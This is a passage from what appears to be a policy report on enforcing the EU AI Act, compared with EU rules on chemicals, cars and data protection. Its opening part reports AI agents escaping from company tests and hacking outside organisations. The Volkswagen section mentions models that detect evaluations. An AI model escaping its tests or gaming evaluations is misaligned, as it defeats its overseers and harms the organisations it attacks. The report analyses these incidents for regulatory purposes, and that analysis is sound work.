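The case may depend on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and it is a stretch to treat an agent's escape as a company putting it into service. The European Commission has also written, in a general explanation of the Act, that research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation".

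Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Commission official who gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

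The comparison helps explain why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Commission has it. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether a model has been released, not on the damage it does. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as planned tests of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape does not count as one.

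The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if events before release didn't count. The companies could reply that the duty begins only when they release the model and then covers how they developed it. On that reading, the law would not apply to a model that is never released, even if it caused damage during testing.

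The Commission could also focus on models already on sale. Both companies sell advanced models in the EU and have signed the Code, so they must manage the risks of those models. If the same staff and security measures protect released and unreleased models, an escape is evidence of how well the company manages those risks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research.

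Using a model internally is different from testing it. According to the Act's preamble, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, a system used for research remains subject to the Act unless its developer built it and put it into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that writes a company's software every day might therefore be covered, while the same agent in a test would not be. But the Act covers a company's own use of a system only in the EU, so this argument would be stronger for an office in Dublin than for a laboratory in San Francisco.

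Only the Court of Justice can settle how broad the exemption is. A broad exemption would leave a gap in the rules during testing, when models may have the fewest safeguards because testers often remove them to find out what a model can do. But a narrow one could make researchers unsure whether an ordinary experiment is regulated. The Commission doesn't seem to want a new law. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents.

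A fine would not compensate the organisations that the agents hacked. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed compensation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Benifei sees gaps in the law since the withdrawal of a proposed directive on AI liability.

### How a national authority withdraws a system

Under Article 70, each EU country must have at least one market surveillance authority. The authority responsible depends on the product. For example, the authority for medical devices also checks the AI in them, and financial supervisors generally check high-risk AI used by banks.

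Suppose applicants in Spain complain that a hiring tool rejects older people. Under Article 74, the national authority can demand the provider's technical documentation and the tool's training and test data. It can also obtain the tool under a false identity and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in age. It may demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

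If the tool poses a risk and breaks the rules, Article 79 sets out what follows:

1. The authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. The provider must do so everywhere in the EU where it has sold the tool.
2. If the provider doesn't act, the authority bans or restricts the tool in Spain and informs the Commission and the other member states.
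3. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice.
4. If nobody objects, the other countries must restrict the tool too. If somebody does, the Commission decides whether the Spanish measure was justified.

Fifteen working days may be enough to change a cut-off score but probably not to collect better data and retrain a model. The provider of a seriously biased tool may therefore have to withdraw it from the market while correcting it. For an online service, withdrawal could mean blocking customers in the EU. Neither correction nor withdrawal changes past hiring decisions, so a rejected applicant seeking compensation has to rely on discrimination law.

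### Systems that moved to the AI Office

In Article 75, the European Parliament and Council made several exceptions to the AI Office's sole supervision of systems built on a company's own model:

| System | Supervisor of its provider |
|---|---|
| Model company's own hiring tool | AI Office |
| Model company's own system for controlling a power grid | National authority |
| Bank's credit-scoring system, built on the bank's own model | National financial supervisor |
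| Model company's own tool for helping judges apply the law | National authority |
| AI in a medical device | National authority for medical devices |

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT on two grounds, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it, and because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. National authorities still supervise an employer that uses a model company's hiring tool. If the tool discriminates, the AI Office would examine how the model company built it, and a national authority would examine how the employer used it.

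In some respects, Article 75a gives the Office broader powers over these systems than a national authority has. The Office can order a company to keep documents and to explain how a system works. If a company obstructs an inspection, the Office can get help from the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can recover the full cost of its work when it finds a breach, and it must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments.

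It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. For model providers, Article 101 provides only for fines, although the regulation on proceedings mentions daily penalties when it sets time limits. A company that withholds information about its chatbot could therefore face daily penalties, but only a fine if the information concerns the underlying model.

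A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if a tool is rejecting applicants every day.

### What equality bodies and data protection authorities can do

Market surveillance authorities know product safety better than discrimination law. Article 77 therefore gives a role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. An equality body that receives several complaints about one hiring tool can request the documentation it needs for its work. If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and it takes part in that test.

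Under the original Act, these bodies could request the documentation themselves. Since July 2026, they have had to go through the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the provider if necessary. Providers now deal with one authority instead of several, but an equality body has to wait for that authority, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws, so a data protection authority can still question a company directly about personal data.

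### Staff, money and missing authorities

By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the Act requires. Member states were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities when they compared experiences on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The delay already matters because national authorities are supposed to enforce the bans on practices such as social scoring, which have applied since February 2025. People in a country without an authority have no designated office to complain to.

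The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The unit has about two people for each of the 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, though not all of them have a model with systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission also put out a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it evaluate models.

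Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving field. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised his remarks together with a New York Times report that a lack of staff and money had held enforcement back. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, so his criticism is more than routine opposition.

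Virkkunen has answered that the AI Office has started enforcing the rules and that companies now have to provide information and access. Before August 2026, the Office could only request these. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Office's work. The Office can run evaluations on the provider's own computers, so it does not have to build expensive facilities.

Still, someone has to design the tests and interpret the results. Forty people can question companies about their reports and perhaps examine a few models in depth, but they can't repeat the evaluations of every advanced model. In an open letter in November, several organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

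The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and requires that the Office have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The law therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of staffing or funding, and the Office has to compete for both with the EU's other priorities each year.

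## How European rules on chemicals, cars and data protection spread

European authorities have power only over AI that someone sells or uses in Europe. But European rules in other fields have changed products and laws far beyond the EU, and EU leaders are proud of it. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, told a security conference in 2022 that European standards "tend to become global standards", according to ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical report from a US think tank. Michel's examples included chemicals and data protection.

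Countries can adopt another country's regulations to different degrees. With car brakes, for example, a country can copy the rule that a car must stop within a certain distance. It can also copy the test method, which fixes the car's speed and load and how testers measure the distance. Or it can accept the result, so that a car tested in Germany can go on sale in Japan without another brake test. A country that copies only the rule may still make manufacturers repeat every test.

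### Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect

The best-known explanation comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. She argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can set rules for the world without treaties or threats, and expanded the argument into a book in 2020.

Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where companies follow an EU rule even in countries that never adopted it. For example, a cosmetics company that has to remove an ingredient for its European customers may find it cheapest to sell the new recipe everywhere. The de jure Brussels effect occurs when other governments pass EU-style laws. Sometimes the cosmetics company asks for such a law at home so that its local competitors have the same costs. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book, Bradford (2021) adds that EU rules are detailed and exist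 in many languages, which makes them a convenient template for governments with few specialists.

Companies will apply an EU rule worldwide only under five conditions:

- **Market size:** access to European customers is worth more than the cost of complying.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the EU has the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or exclude those who break them.
- **Strict rules:** the EU's rule is the strictest, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the others too.
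- **Inelastic targets:** the rule concerns something that can't move away. Investors can take their money to another country, but European shoppers stay in Europe.
- **Non-divisibility:** it is cheaper or easier to have one version of a product or practice than several.

The last condition explains most of the differences between fields. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives the example of General Electric's proposed $42 billion takeover of Honeywell, another American company. US authorities had cleared it, but the EU's objection stopped it everywhere, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Working hours are at the other extreme, because an employer can easily follow European rules in Europe and looser ones elsewhere.

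The theory also predicts where EU rules will fail to spread. An EU directive on recycling old cars affected Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost none. Technology companies may be becoming less dependent on Europe. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* reports growing evidence that they are willing to withhold new services from Europeans or offer them a worse version.

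Bradford's conditions explain why a company might follow one rule everywhere, but not why a government would trust a test done in another country. A company that sells the same product in forty countries may still have to prove its safety separately in each one.

### Chemicals: one study, many countries

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, took effect in 2007. It made companies responsible for showing that their chemicals can be used safely. Before then, authorities often had to show that a chemical was dangerous. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

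A company that imports 150 tonnes of a solvent a year has to submit a dossier on the solvent's properties and uses, and on the harm it could do to people and the environment. The required information increases with the tonnage. At 150 tonnes it includes how repeated doses affect animals and whether the solvent harms unborn offspring. Companies that register the same substance share their data to avoid repeating animal tests. A company may also leave out a test if it can justify this, for instance with data on a very similar substance.

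ECHA then checks that the dossier is complete and issues a registration number. It can do so without examining the studies or finding the solvent safe. As with the CE mark, the company remains responsible for what it declares.

REACH fits Bradford's theory well. Dow announced that all its production would comply with REACH, wherever it sold the chemicals. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its products. Running separate production lines for Europe would have cost these companies more than making the same products for every market.

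Governments also copied the law. South Korea passed a similar act in 2013, and Turkey followed in 2017. The United Kingdom kept the text of REACH when it left the EU's single market. But each country runs its own register, so a company that sells the same solvent in the EU and all three countries has to deal with four authorities.

Britain's experience with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, shows that a copied law is of little use without the data behind it. The United Kingdom lost access to the European Chemicals Agency's database, so companies that had already registered a substance with the agency had to register it again in Britain. Many didn't own the studies in the European dossier and would have had to pay the owners to use them. The British government estimated the cost to industry at around £2 billion and postponed the registration deadlines.

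Repeating the studies would have cost far more, but companies seldom need to do so because of an older system run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD publishes guidelines for testing chemicals and principles of "good laboratory practice" for how laboratories organise, record and report their studies. A 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data requires governments to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed both the guidelines and the principles. The system includes 38 members and seven other countries, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) lists the seven as Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

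Suppose the solvent's importer hires a laboratory in India to find out whether it causes mutations in bacteria:

1. The laboratory follows the OECD guideline for this test, which describes the bacteria, the doses and the controls.
2. It keeps the raw data, and staff who didn't take part in the study check the work.
3. India's monitoring authority inspects the laboratory.
4. Inspectors from other countries evaluate the Indian monitoring programme on site, as OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes.
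5. ECHA, South Korea and the other members have to accept the study.

A regulator in Seoul therefore has reason to trust the Indian laboratory's inspectors, so it doesn't need to know the laboratory itself. The OECD estimates that the system saves around €309 million a year. The OECD runs the system and has an interest in a high figure, but the saving is plausible because some animal studies are very expensive and would otherwise have to be repeated.

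Governments accept only the data, so South Korea can read the same study as ECHA and set a stricter limit. This probably made the agreement easier to reach, because each country could still decide how much risk to allow.

The EU can't take much credit for this part. Mutual Acceptance of Data is 26 years older than REACH, and the United States and Japan also belong to it. REACH required registrants to use a testing system that other countries already trusted.

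### What the checks on chemical dossiers found

BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, and the German Environment Agency examined more than 3,800 REACH dossiers for chemicals sold in large quantities to check whether companies had supplied the required information on health and the environment. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes the project's evaluation of 1,814 dossiers for chemicals in the highest volume range, at least 1,000 tonnes a year.

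The last part covered chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Reviewers checked eight "endpoints", properties such as toxicity to reproduction or the tendency to build up in living things. According to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020), on average 45% of the evaluated data for an endpoint complied with the law and 24% did not. The reviewers couldn't decide on the other 31% during the project. Many companies had given reasons for leaving out a test, and judging such reasons can take longer than reading a study.

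The share of deficient dossiers may differ from 24%, because one dossier can fail on several endpoints. *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non-compliant*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS, reports that the share of entries that fell short ranged from 9% for toxicity to reproduction to 46% for toxicity to the environment. If the reviewers assessed environmental toxicity in every dossier, at least 46% of the dossiers had a fault, and the true share would be higher if some dossiers that passed on this endpoint failed on another.

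ECHA's own checks produced even worse figures. By the end of 2013, it had found 69% of more than 1,000 dossiers non-compliant, as an ECHA director reported in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2020, it checked 271 dossiers and drafted demands for more data in 240 cases, according to CIRS's *2020 compliance check results*. These results don't represent all registrations, because ECHA mostly picks dossiers it expects to have gaps. The German figures were better, but still bad for a law that had been in force for a decade.

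In reply to the German review, ECHA pointed out that a large majority of companies supply the missing information once it formally demands it. CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018) reproduces the statement. This is reassuring only about the companies that ECHA checked. The law required it to check only 5% of the dossiers, so most companies could expect not to be checked.

ECHA (2019) announced that the minimum share of dossiers it checks in each tonnage band would rise from 5% to 20%, which would cover about 30% of all registered substances. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) made the change law and described the deficient dossiers as a problem requiring urgent action. Companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers by then, according to a Commission statement in CosmeticOBS's *REACH*, so the minimum number to check rose from about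 4,500 to about 18,000. ECHA also promised to screen all the substances registered by 2018. ChemistryViews' *More Checks for REACH Registrations* gives the deadlines as 2023 for those above 100 tonnes a year and 2027 for the rest.

South Korea and Turkey modelled their laws on REACH and passed them before the EU made this correction. At that time, the EU didn't yet know, or hadn't yet admitted, how badly its own checks were working.

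### Cars: approvals that cross borders

European governments approve a car model before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer chooses which member state's approval authority to apply to. A technical service, often a private testing company that the authority has designated, runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them. If the model passes, its approval is valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved model.

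A UN agreement of 1958 extends this method to countries outside the EU. It covers mainly parts and systems, such as headlamps, brakes and seat belts. Each regulation contains both a requirement and the test for it. A country chooses which regulations to apply and must then accept approvals that other members grant under them. An approved headlamp has a circled E on the glass with a number for the country that approved it, such as 1 for Germany or 4 for the Netherlands. The agreement began among European countries, but Japan, South Korea, Australia and South Africa later joined.

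For cars, the rules, the test methods and the acceptance of test results spread together by treaty. A Japanese manufacturer can have a headlamp approved in Japan and sell it in Germany without a second test. This is worth more to the manufacturer than similar rules alone, because a second test costs money even when the two countries' rules are identical.

The United States stayed out, largely because it checks cars differently. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The government's road safety agency buys some of the cars from dealers, tests them, and can order a recall. The American government therefore issues no safety approval that Germany or Japan could accept, and it doesn't accept theirs. The United States, China and India have joined a second UN agreement, from 1998, meant to reduce such differences. Its members develop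 common technical rules and tests, but they don't have to accept one another's approvals.

Self-certification isn't necessarily the weaker method. American officials test cars already on sale, whereas European authorities for a long time mainly tested samples that manufacturers had prepared. But self-certification works only if officials test enough cars and penalties are high enough to deter violations.

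EU limits on exhaust gases spread because other countries copied them. The EU introduced its Euro 1 limits in 1992 and has tightened them in stages since. India adopted its own version, the Bharat Stages, from 2000, and nearly caught up with Europe in 2020 by going straight from the fourth stage to the sixth. China's first five stages also followed the European ones closely. Its sixth, published in 2016, combined European test procedures with American requirements, for example on fuel vapour.

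Bradford's de facto effect explains little of the spread of European car emission limits. As she notes, manufacturers fit different technology to cars for countries with different limits, so they had no need to sell the cleanest version everywhere. Pressure to adopt the limits came largely from polluted cities. In 1999 India's Supreme Court ordered the early Euro limits for new private cars in Delhi, in a case about the city's air. European rules were attractive because they were ready to use and manufacturers already knew how to meet them.

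India and China took over the European limits and much of the test method. India's laboratory test, however, capped the car's speed at 90 km/h, while the European test at the time went up to 120, so the same limit in grams per kilometre was a somewhat different requirement. Both countries also generally require their own approval, and a European certificate doesn't replace it.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

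In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The European laboratory emissions test took about 20 minutes. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds, which every manufacturer knew in advance. Volkswagen's software could detect the test from clues such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It then switched the pollution controls fully on and reduced them again on the road. AI testers face a related problem with models that detect when they are being evaluated, though Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the deception.

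The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but the result did not hold outside the laboratory, and nobody was required to check whether it did. EU law had banned the software that caused this difference since 2007, but the authorities mainly repeated the standard test, the one test that cars with the software were certain to pass.

Outsiders took the measurements that exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesel cars to be clean because the US limits were strict, and it hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It hired a team at West Virginia University, which in 2013 fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit,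 so the high readings were evidently not caused by faulty equipment.

California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency investigated the findings. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. It confessed only when the regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. In the US, carmakers certify safety themselves, but emissions need official approval before sale, so the US government had approved the cars too. The difference was that its regulators followed up a suspicious result and had the power to keep new models off the market.

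European officials had similar warnings. The Commission's research centre had found by 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and member states had known about the gap for years, and that national authorities hadn't searched for illegal software. The manufacturer chose the approval authority and paid the technical service, so both had the same incentive to be lenient as notified bodies. As with the PIP breast implants, the checks were predictable and the company prepared for them.

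One of the EU's two changes was to require new diesel and petrol models, from September 2017, to pass a test on real roads. A road test is harder for a car's software to detect than a laboratory test because traffic, weather and driving vary. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, so a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. They later lowered this allowance.

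The other change was Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which reformed type approval and has applied since September 2020. Each member state must test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new vehicles it registered in the previous year. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles must therefore carry out at least 70 tests. The Commission can test cars itself, order a recall across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also reviews the work of the national approval authorities.

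Seventy tests are few for 2.8 million cars, but manufacturers can no longer be sure that officials will stop checking their cars after approval. The reform brought Europe closer to the American method by adding checks on cars taken from the market and a large penalty. Other countries copied the improved test as well as the original rule. India and China both made on-road emissions tests binding in 2023.

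### Data protection: laws without certificates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use information about people. By March 2025, 172 countries had a national privacy law, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025). Sweden passed the first in 1973. Since then an average of 3.3 countries a year have followed, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, count only comprehensive laws and reach a lower total, so the number depends on which laws are included.

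Neither number is good evidence of the EU's influence. Dozens of these laws are older than the GDPR, and the first ones are older than any EU law on the subject. The OECD published privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with a wider membership, opened a data protection treaty for signature in 1981. The count also includes the EU's own members. A more useful measure would be how many countries changed their laws to resemble the European one. Greenleaf (2025) concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that such revisions now matter more than new laws.

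The EU rewards countries whose data protection laws resemble its own. A company may freely send personal data from the EU to a country if the Commission has decided that the country protects such data adequately. Without this "adequacy decision", the company usually needs special contracts or other safeguards for each transfer. This incentive influenced legislation long before the GDPR. Canada wanted an adequacy decision when it drafted its federal privacy law of 2000, and it received one in 2001. CEPA, a think tank that maps GDPR-style laws, says countries adopt them because they want to keep data flowing and because many share Europe's concerns about privacy.

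At the end of 2025, only 15 countries and territories had an adequacy decision. In a study of how EU privacy law spread, Schwartz (2019) found that the EU had bargained with other governments and accepted different routes to adequacy. Japan, for instance, adopted supplementary rules that protect only data from Europe. A Japanese company can therefore protect a Paris customer's data better than an Osaka customer's, which one would not expect if Japan had made the European rule its own.

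The United States received an adequacy decision although it has no general federal privacy law. The decision covers only companies that join a special framework by self-certifying that they follow its principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because US intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Companies that relied on them immediately had to find another legal basis for transferring data.

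An adequacy decision covers a country's laws and authorities but doesn't show that any particular company obeys the rules. The GDPR provides a voluntary certificate for that, which an accredited body or a data protection authority can issue for up to three years. A hospital choosing a company to store its patient files could ask for such a certificate instead of investigating each bidder.

GDPR certification started slowly. Luxembourg adopted the first national scheme in 2022, four years after the GDPR took effect, and the first EU-wide scheme was approved in October of that year. Before anyone could certify a company, the authorities had to agree on criteria and on who was competent to apply them. The certificate also has limited value, because it doesn't protect a company from investigations or fines. Many countries had already written their GDPR-style laws by the time the first schemes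 existed, so they could copy the article on certification but had no working practice to follow.

### Whether companies applied the GDPR worldwide

When the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere. Two studies then tested whether this was typical and reached different conclusions.

Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, asked people in Canada and the EU to request their personal data from 35 airlines and social media companies. They compared the answers with those from similar studies in 2013. The odds of a helpful answer rose by an estimated 150% for requests under EU law and by 137% for requests outside it. Canada's federal law hadn't changed in the meantime, so it couldn't explain the improvement there. Before the GDPR, 9 of 33 privacy policies mentioned the right to complain to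 an authority, and afterwards 34 of 35 did.

The comparison rests on little data. Only 11 of the earlier requests fell outside EU law, and just one had received a helpful answer. Mahieu and colleagues put the probability of a real improvement outside EU law at only 82%. Several social media companies had also introduced tools that let users download their data, and might have done so without the GDPR.

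Their explanation is that the right to see one's data barely changed in 2018 in either Europe or Canada, and that the main change was that European authorities could now impose heavy fines. If this explanation is correct, companies treated Canadians better because the EU had begun to take enforcement seriously rather than because it had written a better rule.

Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, followed the privacy policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to 2019 and closely read those of 150 US websites, checking them against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 policies met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. Airbnb at first let everyone ask to have their data deleted, but its later policy offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

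Websites can evidently treat people differently by country, which weakens the idea that data can't be divided. Frankenreiter also tested whether costs explain why some companies still chose a single policy. Large websites chose one most often, whereas the cost explanation predicts that small ones would, because a second system is a heavier burden for them. Dating and adult websites were also more likely to give everyone the same rights, probably because their users care a lot about discretion. A company that applies European rules to protect its reputation can stop when its customers no longer care about privacy.

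Two differences between the studies help reconcile their findings. Mahieu and colleagues studied large multinational companies, which were also the most likely to adopt a uniform policy in Frankenreiter's sample. Their Canadian participants used a right that Canadian law already gave them, whereas American law mostly lacked such a right. The GDPR may have made companies better at obeying similar laws elsewhere without persuading many of them to offer new rights where no law required them.

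Scholars also disagree about how much the EU influenced governments. In *Catalyzing Privacy Law*, Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2019) argue that California, not Brussels, set off the wave of privacy laws in American states, since European law had existed for more than two decades without producing one. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success but counts California's privacy law among those that the GDPR inspired. Both accounts can be right, because Californian campaigners could borrow European ideas and other states could then find it easier to follow California than a foreign power.

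Crum contrasts Bradford's Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which governments watch one another's attempts and copy what seems to work. China's sixth emission stage, which combines European and American elements, fits the second description better. Influence can also run in both directions, since Schwartz found that the EU had drawn on privacy innovations from elsewhere.

### When the checking travelled with the rules

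| Case | What spread | By which channel | How well the checking worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | REACH-style laws and product recipes; separately, test methods and acceptance of laboratory studies | Company decisions and copying by governments; for studies, an OECD agreement | Inspectors monitor laboratories, but many EU dossiers lacked required data; the EU raised its checking target from 5% to 20% |
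| Cars | Safety rules, tests and approvals; Euro emission limits without approvals | The 1958 agreement; for emissions, copying by governments | Approval missed Volkswagen's fraud; the EU added road tests and checks on cars already sold |
| Data protection | Laws and some company practices, but hardly any certificates | Adequacy decisions, domestic politics and companies' concern for their reputation | Fines seem to have improved compliance; certification began only in 2022 |

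European rules spread in all three areas, but other countries accepted European test results only where governments had signed an agreement to do so. Market pressure could lead Dow to use one standard for all its chemicals, but it didn't lead South Korea to accept an EU chemical registration or India to accept a European emissions approval.

The two successful agreements also relied on precise tests. Two competent laboratories that measure the same headlamp should get nearly the same result, and an OECD guideline describes a study in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it. The GDPR, by contrast, requires "appropriate" security, which two auditors can interpret differently in good faith. A foreign authority that accepted an auditor's certificate would therefore also be accepting that auditor's interpretation of the word.

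Mutual acceptance also spreads mistakes. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval from the most careless member counts as much as one from the strictest, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. OECD countries address this risk by evaluating one another's inspection programmes. The EU began regular reviews of its car approval authorities only after Volkswagen's emissions fraud, more than half a century after European governments first agreed to accept one another's approvals.

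## Whether other countries accept or copy European AI assessments

A company in Toronto that sells a hiring tool to employers in Germany, South Korea and California can reuse much of the evidence from one assessment. For example, a test of how often the tool rejects suitable applicants over fifty is useful in both Berlin and Seoul if the test includes CVs like those of Korean applicants. But the company's declaration that the tool complies with the EU Act has no legal force in Korea or California. The Act also lets the company assess a hiring tool itself, through internal control, so no notified body issues a certificate that a foreign authority could accept.

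A face recognition company may have such a certificate. Treaties mostly determine whether a Canadian laboratory could issue one and whether another country would accept it.

### Article 39 and the missing agreements

Notified bodies normally have to be established in an EU country. Article 39 makes an exception for bodies elsewhere if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the requirements of Article 31 or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance" (text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*).

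A Canadian laboratory authorised this way would still examine the face recognition system under the EU Act, but the company would not have to hire an auditor on another continent. If Canada had its own requirements, the system would have to meet those separately. Most mutual recognition agreements work like this. For example, an Australian body checks radios bound for Europe against European rules, and a European body does the same for Australian rules when radios are bound for Australia.

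The EU has agreements of this kind with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, among others. Each lists the products and laws it covers, and none appears to list the AI Act. Recital 127, in the Act's non-binding preamble, says the European Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and try to conclude such agreements.

Earlier agreements suggest this will be slow. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that worked for telecommunications equipment, but its parts on electrical safety and medical devices never became fully operational. Switzerland's arrangement for medical devices worked until May 2021, when the EU declined to update it during a wider political dispute. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative in the EU, and the EU stopped recognising certificates from the Swiss notified body. An agreement on AI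 would need more frequent updates than one on radios, so a similar dispute could interrupt it at any time.

Canada also has no general AI law that requires an outside assessment, so European bodies would gain no work there in return for letting Canadian bodies certify AI systems for the EU. The easiest first step would probably be to add the AI Act to an existing agreement on a product such as medical devices, where both sides already use outside assessors.

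A government can also accept foreign approvals without a treaty. Britain accepts the CE mark indefinitely on many kinds of product, although the EU stopped accepting certificates from British bodies after Brexit. Britain couldn't simply accept the mark for AI too, because it has no equivalent AI requirements for the mark to satisfy.

Norway is a special case because it belongs to the European single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Its laboratories could become ordinary notified bodies once the EEA countries have adopted the Act, which they haven't finished doing. Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, reports that on 30 October the Norwegian government opened a consultation on the EU's July amendments and was still preparing its own AI law.

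### Certificates that need no treaty

Private certificates are easier to use across borders. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A private certifier can certify a company that meets it, normally for three years with a surveillance audit each year. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both had certificates by January 2025.

A German employer that receives such a certificate from Toronto has probably never heard of the Canadian certifier, but it can rely on a chain of checks. Canada's accreditation body assesses the certifier, and accreditation bodies from other countries assess Canada's. Accreditation bodies that pass sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. The International Accreditation Forum ran this arrangement until it merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation in 2026.

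The method resembles the OECD system for chemical studies, except that governments haven't promised to accept the results. The German employer may choose to trust the certificate, but a German market surveillance authority doesn't have to.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This should make certificates more comparable, because a certifier could otherwise win clients by sending a general management auditor for a day or two. Customers have less basis for judging certificates issued before the standard existed, though these may be just as good.

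None of this turns ISO/IEC 42001 into a product test, because the certificate covers only the company's management of AI.

### From ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286

The Toronto company already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and now wants to meet EN 18286, the European standard for a provider's quality management system. It doesn't have to start again. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British standards body's page on the text, the standard explains how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the general quality standard ISO 9001. The company could use that comparison to make a list like this one:

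| Part of the company's system | What carries over | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Roles, training, internal audits and management reviews | A quality policy aimed at compliance with the Act |
| Risks | The method, the records and any impact assessments | The risks each tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, treated as Article 9 requires |
| Data and suppliers | Existing controls and contracts | Evidence for Article 10, and access to information about the model inside the tool |
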